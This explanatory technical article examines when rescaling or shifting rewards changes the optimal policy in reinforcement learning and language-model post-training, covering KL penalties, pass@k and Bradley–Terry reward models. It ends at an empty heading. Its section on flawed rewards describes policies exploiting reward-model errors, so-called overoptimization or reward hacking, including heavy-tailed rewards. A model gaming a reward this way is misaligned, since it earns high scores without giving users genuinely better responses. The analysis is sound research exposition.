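# When reward scale changes the learned policy: regularized, multi-reward and risk-sensitive training

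## Reward scale and the case in which it does not matter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn high rewards. A reward is a number the agent receives after each action. A chess program might receive 1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for every other move. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, or state.

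Actions affect later rewards, so training aims to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the whole run, rather than the next reward alone. Many set-ups discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by gamma to the power t, where gamma lies between 0 and 1. With gamma at 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts for about 0.35. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. The standard objective is the expected return, which averages over the randomness in both the policy and the environment. An optimal policy maximizes this average.

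Developers train language models in the same way, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network that learns to score responses, usually from pairwise human preferences. These scores have no natural unit, so one reward model's scores may range from -1 to 1 and another's from 0 to 50, even if both rank every response the same way.

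Moving from one such scale to another replaces the reward R with cR + b, a positive affine transformation in which the scale c is greater than 0 and the shift b can be any number. Under the standard objective, this usually does not change which policy is best. Most objectives in current use add something to the standard one, and under these the transformation often does change the best policy.

### Why a change of units leaves the best policy alone

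Take a task in which every run has the same number of steps, or in which no run ever ends. Write J(pi) for the expected return of a policy pi under the original reward R. Multiplying every reward by c multiplies the return of every run by c. Adding b at every step gives every run the same extra total, B = b(1 + gamma + gamma² + ...), which comes to b/(1 - gamma) in an endless task. Expectation is linear, meaning that the average of cX + B is c times the average of X, plus B. So the new expected return is

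J_new(pi) = c J(pi) + B.

Now compare two policies. The difference between their new scores is c times the old difference, because B cancels. Since c is positive, whichever policy was ahead is still ahead. The whole ranking of policies survives, not only the winner. (A negative c would turn the ranking upside down, and c = 0 would make every policy equally good.)

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) applies the same argument to individual actions, using Q-values. A Q-value is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) works out how adding a constant to every reward shifts values in tasks that never end. With a discount factor gamma of 0.9, adding 0.1 to every reward raises the value of every state by 1 but leaves each action's advantage, how much better it does than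 a baseline, unchanged. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out a parallel familiar to economists, that preferences over lotteries determine a utility function only up to a positive affine transformation, with the return here serving as the utility.

For example, suppose a language model has three possible responses to a prompt and gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before training. A reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so the untrained model's expected reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. The best policy gives the third response with probability 1 and earns 2. The same policy is best at every positive scale, whether the scores are 0, 100 and 200 or 0, 0.001 and 0.002, because the third response only has to score higher than the others, by however little.

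### Episodes of different lengths

The proof works only if the shift adds the same total, B, to the return of every episode. This condition fails when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts.

Suppose stopping after one step earns 1 and continuing for three steps earns 1.5 in total, with no discounting. Continuing is better. If we subtract 1 from the reward at every step, stopping earns 0 and continuing earns -1.5, so stopping becomes better. The choice reverses because the subtraction applies once to the shorter run and three times to the longer one. Subtracting any amount greater than 0.25 per step also reverses it. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c never does, because 1.5c is always greater than c.

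According to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), adding a constant to every reward cannot change the set of optimal policies if all trajectories from a given state have equal length, but it can if their lengths differ. Formally, a finished episode counts as an endless stay in a terminal state where the reward is 0. The constant is added to every reward before the end but not to those zeros, so the shift is not really uniform, and it changes the value of continuing the episode.

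The additive constant in a learned reward may be arbitrary, because comparisons between equally long stretches of behavior cannot reveal it. Yet this constant may affect whether the agent tries to finish the task. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) proposes explicitly adding the endless zero-reward transitions after termination, which turns tasks of varying length into continuing ones.

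Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when the agent can end the episode early. *DERAIL* (2020) shows this with a pair of test tasks in which the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. Staying is best when every reward is +1, but subtracting 2 from every reward makes each one -1, so leaving at once becomes best.

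*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found the effect in agents trained with generative adversarial imitation learning, which derives a reward from a classifier trained to distinguish the agent's behavior from an expert's. With an all-positive reward, agents ran to the time limit in every environment and failed to learn the task. All-negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where episodes could end in other ways, they were short and success rates fell. The method's positive and negative rewards differ in shape as well as sign, so these results are weaker evidence about pure shifts than the *DERAIL* tasks, but the failures match the argument's predictions.

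When a reward model scores each response once, at the end, adding a constant to its scores shifts the total reward of every response by the same amount, regardless of length. If the model scored every word instead, the total shift would grow with the number of words and could change which response has the highest reward.

### Potential shaping

Scaling and shifting are not the only harmless changes. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that one can also add a difference in potential. Choose any function Phi that assigns a number to each state, and add

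gamma × Phi(next state) - Phi(state)

to the reward for each step. This is potential shaping. Designers use it to give hints during learning, for instance by assigning higher potential to states closer to a goal.

Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is optimal, because the added terms telescope. In the discounted sum, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. After n steps, only gamma^n × Phi(last state) - Phi(first state) remains, and in an endless discounted task the gamma^n term shrinks to zero. Every run from a given starting state then loses the same amount, regardless of the agent's actions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misreading by explaining that an agent cannot raise its total by repeating a loop, even though individual steps in the loop may carry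 positive shaping rewards.

Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential shaping. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that giving every state the potential b/(gamma - 1) adds exactly b to each reward. In episodes that end, the leftover term gamma^n × Phi(last state) does not vanish. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains, following earlier work by Grzes, that this term can change which policy is optimal. The usual fix is to require a potential of zero in terminal states, as Skalse and colleagues do. A nonzero constant potential cannot meet that requirement, which gives another explanation of the episode-length exception.

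Skalse and Abate proved that, for endless discounted tasks, two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and a third change. This third change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the action's average reward.

### Same target, different training run

All of this concerns the policy that maximizes the objective. Even when reward scale doesn't change that policy, it can affect the course of training and whether training reaches that policy.

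Most methods adjust a network's parameters along a gradient, which points in the direction in which the objective rises fastest. Multiplying the rewards by 10 multiplies the gradient by 10, so plain gradient ascent takes steps ten times as long. Dividing the learning rate by 10 undoes the change, as *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) notes for one family of algorithms. If the learning rate isn't adjusted, scaling rewards up may make the steps so long that training fails, and scaling them down may make the steps so short that training stops far from the optimum.

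The Adam optimizer removes most of this dependence. It keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. In the simplified form given by *Differentially Private Generation of Small Images* (2020), it moves each parameter by the learning rate times m divided by the square root of v. Making the gradient ten times larger makes both m and the square root of v ten times larger, so the factor cancels. *Unit Scaling* (2023) states that this requires the factor to be constant over all steps and epsilon, a small number that Adam adds to the denominator, to be zero. In practice epsilon is not zero, so very small rewards can still shrink the updates. Plain gradient descent does not cancel the factor, and *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends dividing its steps by the size of the gradient.

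Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, introduces another dependence on reward scale. One common implementation of PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, caps the combined length of the policy and value networks' gradients at 0.5, according to *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020). This cap leaves a gradient of length 0.2 unchanged but shortens one ten times larger from 2 to 0.5, so the gradient that reaches the optimizer grows only by a factor of 2.5.

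*ClipUp* (2020) compared the ClipUp and Adam optimizers on a simulated lunar lander, using the raw rewards, the rewards multiplied by 1000, and the rewards divided by 1000, with ten runs of 50 iterations for each setting. The rescaling did not change the task or its best policy. ClipUp, which normalizes the gradient before each step, gave the same results at all three scales, while Adam's sensitivity to the scale varied with its step size. The policy had only 16 parameters and was trained by evolutionary search, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about large networks, but the result shows that reward scale may not cancel completely in practice even when it does in theory.

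Shifts can also alter the course of learning. An agent that learns Q-values usually starts with estimates near zero. Adding a large positive constant to the rewards puts the true values well above those estimates. Actions the agent has already tried then look better than untried ones, so it tends to repeat them. Subtracting a constant makes untried actions look better, so the agent explores more. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* uses both effects deliberately. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, had proved the general version, that a learner with potential shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values include the potential. That proof covers Q-values stored in a table, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns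 against extending it to neural networks without qualification.

Different learning curves at two reward scales do not show that the best policy has changed. A fair comparison requires tuning the learning rate separately at each scale or, if the problem is small enough, calculating the best policy exactly.

### When the target itself moves

Reward scale changes the best policy when the objective includes another term, or a nonlinear function of the return, that does not scale with the reward.

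Suppose the objective is the expected return minus beta times some cost D(pi), and D depends on the policy but not on the reward. After scaling, the objective is

c J(pi) - beta D(pi) = c [J(pi) - (beta/c) D(pi)].

The c in front of the bracket does not affect which policy is best, but the penalty inside the bracket now has an effective coefficient of beta/c. Making the rewards ten times larger therefore has the same effect on the best policy as making the penalty ten times weaker. If beta is also multiplied by c, the best policy does not change. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this fact to make different reward transformations comparable.

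The second half of the test covers attitudes to risk. Multiplying rewards by c multiplies the mean and standard deviation of the return by c, but the variance by c². Rescaling therefore shifts a fixed trade-off between mean and variance, but not one between mean and standard deviation.

Two quantities appear again and again in the role of D. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. In language-model training the comparison is usually with a reference model, pi_ref, often the model as it stood before this stage of training. For each response, take the logarithm of its probability under pi divided by its probability under pi_ref, then average over the responses that pi gives:

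KL(pi || pi_ref) = sum over y of pi(y) × ln[pi(y) / pi_ref(y)].

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. In the three-response example, the reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so a policy that always gives the third response has a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30 nats. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also depends on their order. For the same policy, KL(pi_ref || pi) is infinite because the policy never gives two of the responses that the reference model gives.

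The second quantity is entropy, which measures how random a policy is. It is the average of -ln pi(y) over the policy's own responses. For the reference model, it is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats. Always giving the third response has an entropy of 0, and choosing evenly among the three has the maximum, ln 3, or 1.10. An objective may add entropy as a bonus. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain that the plain objective always has a solution with no randomness, while the best policy under an entropy bonus gives every action some probability. Skalse and Abate proved that, for a fixed bonus, potential shaping still preserves the best policy, but positive scaling can change it.

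Both quantities depend only on probabilities, so rescaling the reward does not change them. With a KL penalty of beta times KL(pi || pi_ref) and beta equal to 1, the reference model scores 0.5 because its penalty is zero. A policy that always gives the third response scores 2 - 2.30 = -0.30. If the rewards are doubled, the reference model scores 1 and the third-response policy scores 4 - 2.30 = 1.70, which reverses their order. The best policy under the penalty is neither of these, because it spreads its probability over all three responses.

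## KL penalties: reward scale sets the distance from the reference model

A short formula gives the policy that maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty. It shows how far changing the reward scale moves that policy from the reference model.

### The exponential tilt

Fix one prompt and write the objective as a sum over the possible responses y:

J(pi) = sum over y of pi(y) × [R(y) - beta × ln(pi(y)/pi_ref(y))].

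*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a compact proof of where the maximum lies. R(y) equals beta times the logarithm of exp(R(y)/beta), so the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(pi) = -beta × sum over y of pi(y) × ln[pi(y) / (pi_ref(y) exp(R(y)/beta))].

The products pi_ref(y) exp(R(y)/beta) do not sum to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

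pi*(y) = pi_ref(y) exp(R(y)/beta) / Z.

In terms of pi*, the objective becomes

J(pi) = -beta × KL(pi || pi*) + beta × ln Z.

The last term does not depend on pi. The first term is at most zero, and it is zero only when pi equals pi*, so pi* is the only best policy. Its score, beta × ln Z, is a softened version of the highest available reward.

In *Lecture 10* of an online course on post-training, Lambert calls pi* the reward-tilted reference. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(R/beta), then divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to 1. The reward appears only in the ratio R/beta, so multiplying it by c again gives an effective coefficient of beta/c. Adding a constant b to every response's reward multiplies both the numerator and Z by exp(b/beta), so the constant cancels.

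The constant added to the reward can differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model can score every answer to one question five points too high without changing the best policy, but the best policy does change if the model exaggerates the differences between those scores.

Z also cancels when we compare two responses. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the resulting formula throughout their analysis:

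ln[pi*(y1)/pi*(y2)] = ln[pi_ref(y1)/pi_ref(y2)] + [R(y1) - R(y2)]/beta.

Beta thus sets how many points of reward correspond to one unit of log-probability. Raising a response's reward by beta points multiplies its odds against any other response by e, or about 2.72.

### The three responses at four scales

The running example has reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With beta fixed at 1, the best policy at each scale is as follows.

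| Rewards | First response | Second response | Third response | KL(pi* \|\| pi_ref), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.569 | 0.315 | 0.116 | 0.002 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 0.30 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0.072 | 0.268 | 0.660 | 1.06 |
| 0, 10, 20 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.30 |

The policy barely differs from the reference model at the smallest scale, and at the largest it is almost the policy that would be best with no penalty. The responses have the same reward ranking in every row, but the most likely response is the first at the smallest scale, the second at the original scale and the third after doubling.

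The ratio formula gives the exact point at which each switch happens. The reference model produces the second response three times as often as the third, so the third becomes more likely than the second once its reward is higher by more than beta × ln 3, or 1.10. GX-Chen and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind in a simulation with two high-reward regions, one with a reward of 0.75 that was common under the reference model and a rarer one with a reward of 1. The formula predicted a switch at a beta of about 0.132, and the trained policy's preference reversed between 0.15 and 0.10.

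### How far a small tilt moves the policy

When the tilt is weak, the distance depends on only two numbers, beta and the variance of the reward under the reference model. To see this, write t for 1/beta, and m and v for the mean and variance of the reward under pi_ref. Expanding ln Z in powers of t gives

ln Z = tm + t²v/2 + smaller terms.

The derivative of ln Z with respect to t is the average reward under the tilted policy, which is therefore about m + tv. Taking the logarithm of pi*/pi_ref and averaging over pi* shows that the divergence equals t times this average reward, minus ln Z. The terms in m cancel, leaving t²v - t²v/2. So

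KL(pi* || pi_ref) ≈ Var(R) / (2 beta²).

*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) states the general rule behind this result: for small changes in a model's parameters, KL grows with the square of the change. Here the only parameter is t.

In the example, the variance is 0.45. At a tenth of the original scale, the approximation gives 0.00225 nats, against an exact value of 0.00235. At the original scale it gives 0.225 against 0.297, and at double the scale 0.90 against 1.06. At ten times the scale it is far too high, giving 22.5 nats against 2.30. At that scale the policy gives the third response almost every time, so increasing the scale further can barely move it further from the reference model. If the rewards follow a normal distribution under the reference model, the formula is exact at every scale.

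Where the approximation holds, the gain in average reward is about Var(R)/beta. Doubling the reward scale doubles this gain, measured in the original units, but quadruples the KL divergence from the reference model.

Beta alone doesn't determine how far the policy moves from the reference model, because the distance also depends on the spread of the rewards. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, a beta of about 0.22 puts the optimal policy 10 nats from the reference model. If the standard deviation is 5, the same beta puts it 250 nats away, and beta has to rise to about 1.1 to bring the distance back to 10.

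### Other divergences, and penalties that miss their target

For any penalty that does not depend on the reward, multiplying the reward by c has the same effect on the best policy as dividing beta by c. The shape of the best policy still depends on which penalty is used.

With the opposite direction, KL(pi_ref || pi), GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum

pi(y) = beta × pi_ref(y) / (L - R(y)),

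where L is a number larger than every reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. If R, beta and L are all multiplied by c, nothing changes. In the running example, this penalty gives the three responses probabilities of 0.272, 0.248 and 0.480 at beta = 1. Doubling the rewards gives 0.145, 0.140 and 0.715. At ten times the original rewards, the third response has a probability of about 0.94, whereas under the usual penalty it has more than 0.999. Scale still matters, but the reward now sits in a denominator rather than an exponent, so the policy sharpens more slowly.

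This case matters in practice because some training code penalizes KL(pi_ref || pi) unintentionally. The code estimates the divergence from sampled responses, and an estimate with the right average value can still have the wrong gradient. Zhang and Ba list the common estimators and their gradients. GRPO, an algorithm that scores several responses to each prompt against one another, uses an estimator that has the gradient of KL(pi_ref || pi), calculated token by token.

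Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, describe a more extreme case. The simplest estimator of the KL divergence is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. Subtracting it from the reward gives the correct gradient, but putting it directly in the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without pulling the policy toward the reference model, whatever the value of beta. When the researchers trained two language models on mathematics problems with the estimate in the loss, several runs became unstable. For the Llama model, this happened at every beta they tried except 0.1. Training was stable when they subtracted the same estimate from the reward. The effective coefficient is therefore beta/c only if the code implements the KL penalty correctly.

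### Weak penalties and loss of variety

Training often uses a small KL coefficient, beta, which makes the best policy strongly favor responses with even slightly higher rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference model and differ by 0.1 in reward. At a beta of 0.001, the best policy gives the higher-reward response e^100 times as often, a factor of more than 10^43. Raising the rewards a hundredfold at a beta of 0.1 would have the same effect. They conclude that a loss of variety after training, often called mode collapse, can be the correct solution to the stated objective rather than a failure of the optimizer.

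*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL regularization prevents mode collapse. This appears to contradict the result above, but the two papers use "collapse" for different things. The proof shows that if the reference model gives every response some probability, so does the best policy. This is true at any finite scale, but a response with probability 10^-43 will almost never be sampled.

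Reward scale does not affect the relative odds of two responses with equal rewards. The reward term in the ratio formula is then zero, so the best policy keeps the reference model's odds at every beta. This often applies to mathematics problems, where every correct answer earns 1. If the reference model gives one correct solution 15 times as often as another, the best policy does too, however weak the penalty.

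Experiments only partly support this. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) used a toy problem with 100 actions and two separate regions of equal reward. GRPO covered both regions at every positive beta.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter language model to answer either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. Under the ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs converged on a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the model preferred before training, but some settled on 2. The formula cannot explain a switch to the less likely answer, so chance during training must also have affected the outcome. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward a single outcome to the expected-reward term itself and argues that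 the KL penalty only counteracts it.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy adjusts the rewards in units of beta. Among responses above a quality threshold, their method picks the one most likely under the reference model as an anchor. It then gives every other response above the threshold the anchor's reward plus beta times the log of the ratio between the anchor's probability and that response's probability under the reference model. This addition exactly offsets the differences in probability under the reference model, so all responses above the threshold are equally likely at the optimum.

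On a creative question-answering task, the better of the method's two versions raised the average number of functionally distinct answers from 3.96 with GRPO to 4.62. The score from a separate reward model rose from 1.32 to 1.60. A measure of variety in meaning did not improve. These gains come from one small model, but they fit the formula's prediction that modest changes in reward can have large effects when beta is small.

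### A different scale for each prompt

Using a single c for all prompts changes the overall strength of the penalty, while varying c between prompts also shifts training effort among them. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) shows that a popular training objective does this.

The goal is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 - (1 - p)^k. A small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 - p)^(k-1) times that increase. On a problem the model nearly always solves, raising p further barely increases pass@k, because one of the k attempts would have succeeded anyway.

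Matrenok and colleagues prove that, for rewards of 0 or 1, the best policy under pass@k with a KL penalty is the ordinary exponential tilt with an effective coefficient of

beta / [k(1 - p*)^(k-1)],

where p* is the success rate of that best policy on the prompt. With k = 4, the coefficient is 250 times beta if p* is 0.9, and about beta/2.9 if p* is 0.1. The changeover comes at a success rate of about 0.37. Below it, pass@4 training regularizes less than ordinary training does, and above it more. Multiplying the reward for each prompt by k(1 - p*)^(k-1) and leaving beta alone gives the same policy.

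The formula contains p*, which depends on the policy it is supposed to determine. Matrenok and colleagues get around this with a second equation, which links p* to the reference model's success rate p_ref:

k(1 - p*)^(k-1) = beta × ln[p*(1 - p_ref) / (p_ref(1 - p*))].

The left side falls as p* increases and the right side rises, so they cross exactly once. If beta is 0.5 and the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, the optimal success rate is 7% under ordinary training and 24% under pass@4 training. If the reference model solves the problem half the time, with the same beta, pass@4 training has the lower optimum, at 61% compared with 88% under ordinary training.

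Their method, KAPPO, estimates p_ref from a batch of the reference model's answers before training, solves for p*, and then runs an ordinary algorithm with the adjusted rewards or coefficients. They trained two models, with seven billion and four billion parameters, on a standard set of mathematics problems and tested them on the 2026 AIME, a harder competition. The gains from ordinary training shrank as the test allowed more attempts. Training with k above 1 usually gained less than ordinary training with a single attempt but more with many attempts.

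On the hardest validation problems, KAPPO performed about as well as PKPO, an existing pass@k method, but needed only one fresh answer per prompt at each step, while PKPO needs at least k. The underlying algorithm was otherwise the same at k = 1 and at higher k, so comparing those settings gives good evidence that a prompt-dependent reward scale changes what a model learns.

The exact equivalence with a changed coefficient holds only for rewards of 0 and 1. For continuous rewards, the corresponding goal is the expected best score among k attempts, which requires a nonlinear transformation of the reward. Matrenok and colleagues tested a related version on programming problems, with the share of passed tests as the reward, and saw the same pattern. Some of those runs used GRPO without a KL penalty, which the theory does not cover. GRPO's group normalization also rescales rewards for each prompt,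 but by a different rule.

### Fixing the distance instead of the penalty

The dependence on scale comes from fixing the price of divergence. It disappears if we fix the amount of divergence instead and solve

maximize E[R] subject to KL(pi || pi_ref) ≤ epsilon.

The reward does not affect which policies fall within the budget epsilon. Replacing R with cR + b also preserves their ranking by expected reward, as in the standard problem, so the best policy stays the same.

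Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, adopted a budget for this reason. They noted that the relative scale of the reward and KL terms is arbitrary, which makes the penalty coefficient hard to choose. The solution under a budget is still an exponential tilt, but its coefficient, eta, is now an output of the calculation. For one prompt and a fixed reference model, eta minimizes

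g(eta) = eta × epsilon + eta × ln(sum over y of pi_ref(y) exp(R(y)/eta)).

Multiplying both R and eta by c multiplies g by c, so scaling the reward by c moves the minimum from eta to c × eta and leaves R/eta unchanged. In the running example, a budget of 0.297 nats gives the probabilities 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343 at every scale. A tenfold increase in reward changes only eta, from 1 to 10. Abdolmaleki and colleagues measured the budget from the current policy at each update, so in their algorithm it limits each step rather than the total distance from a fixed starting model.

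When a KL budget is averaged over many prompts, rescaling the rewards leaves the policy unchanged only if every prompt's rewards are multiplied by the same factor. By the weak-tilt formula, a prompt whose rewards have twice the usual standard deviation uses four times the usual number of nats, which leaves less of the budget for the other prompts.

Language-model developers have approximated a budget by adjusting beta during training. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did so because runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. Their controller measures the relative error

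e = (current KL - target KL) / target KL,

limits it to the range from -0.2 to 0.2, and multiplies beta by 1 + 0.1e. If the policy has drifted too far, beta rises and pulls it back. They set the target at 6 nats for training a model to write descriptively and at 10 nats for positive sentiment.

Such a controller restores the invariance only after beta has settled. Each update can change beta by at most 2%, so compensating for a tenfold increase in reward takes at least 117 updates. In the meantime the penalty is too weak, and the policy may overshoot the target. Even two runs with the same final KL can have different policies. Ziegler and colleagues found that their policies earned noticeably less reward than the best possible policy at the same divergence, although longer training mostly closed the gap.

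Lambert reports that fixed coefficients are now more common and cites a value of 0.05 in one open training library. Many recipes for reasoning and tool use have dropped the penalty, including those for the open models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. In one of Lambert's projects, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set beta to zero. Without a penalty, the objective has no KL term to balance against the reward, so the distance from the starting model depends on the course of training. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that policies typically stay close to the starting model because developers rarely train them to convergence.

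### Scale and flawed rewards

A reward model only approximates what people want, and it is most reliable on responses like those in its training data. The penalty keeps the policy near such responses. Raising the reward scale doesn't change the reward model's errors, but it lets the policy exploit them more.

Suppose the third response in the running example is worthless and the reward model has overrated it. The true values are 0, 1 and 0, while the scores remain 0, 1 and 2. The reference model's true average is 0.30. The best policy's true average is 0.38 at the original scale, 0.27 at double the scale and almost zero at ten times the scale, while the reward model's average score keeps rising. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites experiments in which Gao and colleagues found the same pattern, called overoptimization, in real training. True performance started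 to fall once the KL divergence had grown too large.

The effective coefficient does not determine the outcome by itself. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examined training that periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. If every round reaches its optimum, k rounds multiply the original reference probabilities by exp(R/beta) k times, which is the same as dividing beta by k or multiplying the reward by k. The reward model's scores in the experiments matched this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with the resets than with a single run at a lower beta. The two methods evidently produced different policies, even though the formula gives both the same optimum.

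Kwa and colleagues identify a type of error that rescaling the reward cannot fix. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. They prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies get an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t². A policy could produce such scores with probability 10/t and otherwise behave like the reference model. This adds at least 10 to the average reward. The divergence is about 0.08 nats when t is 1,000 and about 0.00015 when t is a million. If the extreme scores are errors, the responses behind them may be no better than the reference model's. The average reward then rises sharply while true quality barely changes, which is the outcome the paper's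 title refers to.

Multiplying a heavy-tailed reward by 0.001 leaves it heavy-tailed. The sum Z is still infinite at every beta, so the penalized objective has no best policy at any reward scale. A KL budget does not fix this, because policies within the budget can have arbitrarily high expected reward. The problem does not occur when the reward has an upper bound.

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit if the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. Under those conditions, a larger reward scale would help. They add that independence probably fails in practice.

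They also measured the tails of two open reward models. One model's scores on random text looked approximately normal. The other's scores on random text were ambiguous, but its scores on 16,000 passages written by a language model also looked approximately normal. A search for unusually high-scoring text found nothing that a policy could exploit while staying close to the reference model. A policy that produced the best passage 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference model, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. These results suggest that the two models' errors are light-tailed, though such a search can miss rare extremes.

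## Where the scale of a preference-trained reward comes from

Under a KL penalty, doubling the spread of a reward model's scores has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient beta. When a reward model learns from pairwise comparisons, that spread depends on how consistently people chose between the responses, how developers trained the model, and when they stopped training.

### Reward measured in log-odds

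Most such reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer response y1 to response y2 with probability

P = sigma(R(y1) - R(y2)), where sigma(d) = 1/(1 + exp(-d)).

Rearranging gives ln[P/(1 - P)] = R(y1) - R(y2), so the difference in reward is the log-odds of the preference. If y1 scores 1 higher than y2, the odds of preferring it are e to 1, or 73%. If it scores 2 higher, the preference is 88%. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the scores of 0, 1 and 2 in the running example came from a well-fitted model, people would choose the third response over the second 73% of the time.

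The unit of reward is tied to the noise in people's judgments. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry model as a random utility model, in which each response has a fixed underlying reward and each judgment adds noise from a Gumbel distribution. The difference between two of these noise terms follows a logistic distribution, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula from that assumption. In these units, the noise in a single comparison has a standard deviation of about 1.8.

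Suppose careful raters prefer one answer to another 90% of the time, while hurried raters, who make more mistakes, prefer it only 70% of the time. The fitted reward difference is 2.20 for the careful raters and 0.85 for the hurried ones, although the answers are the same. With beta at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the better answer's odds by about 3.5 billion using the careful raters' reward and about 4,800 using the hurried raters'. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives the noise its own coefficient and derives a bound that depends on the size of the noise relative to the spread of the true rewards.

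### What the comparisons leave open

Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves R(y1) - R(y2) unchanged, so the constant cannot be inferred from comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that the constant also cancels under a KL penalty, so it does not change the optimal policy.

Enough comparisons can determine a reward's scale because doubling every score changes the predicted preferences, for example from 73% to 88%. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the fitted reward approaches the true one, up to an added constant, as the number of comparisons grows. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) states this result but also proves that with finite data the fitted reward can be arbitrarily bad at predicting new comparisons. The probability of such a failure is small with three responses but can approach 1 with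 many more.

The scale can be recovered because raters are inconsistent. If raters always picked the better response, their choices would reveal only the order of the responses. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) explain in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that such choices look the same whether a person has a strong preference or is breaking a tie. With many noisy comparisons by one person, we could recover that person's utilities up to a constant.

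This stops working when the comparisons come from people who want different things. Suppose 30% of people value the first response 5 points above the second, and the other 70% value it 1 point below. The first response is ahead by 0.8 points on average, but it wins only 48.6% of comparisons, so its fitted reward is slightly lower than the second's. This happens because the sigmoid flattens for large differences, so a strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one.

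Gölz and colleagues calculate how much this can reduce average utility. In their setting, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a coefficient multiplies the differences between utilities before they enter the Bradley–Terry formula. With a coefficient of 5 and one comparison per person, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best achievable average utility. Fitting a single reward model and then training within a KL budget can do much worse, with a loss that grows exponentially in the coefficient.

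These are worst cases, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists differences between annotators among the ordinary ways the Bradley–Terry model fails. Another is a preference cycle. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences.

### Same ranking, different scale

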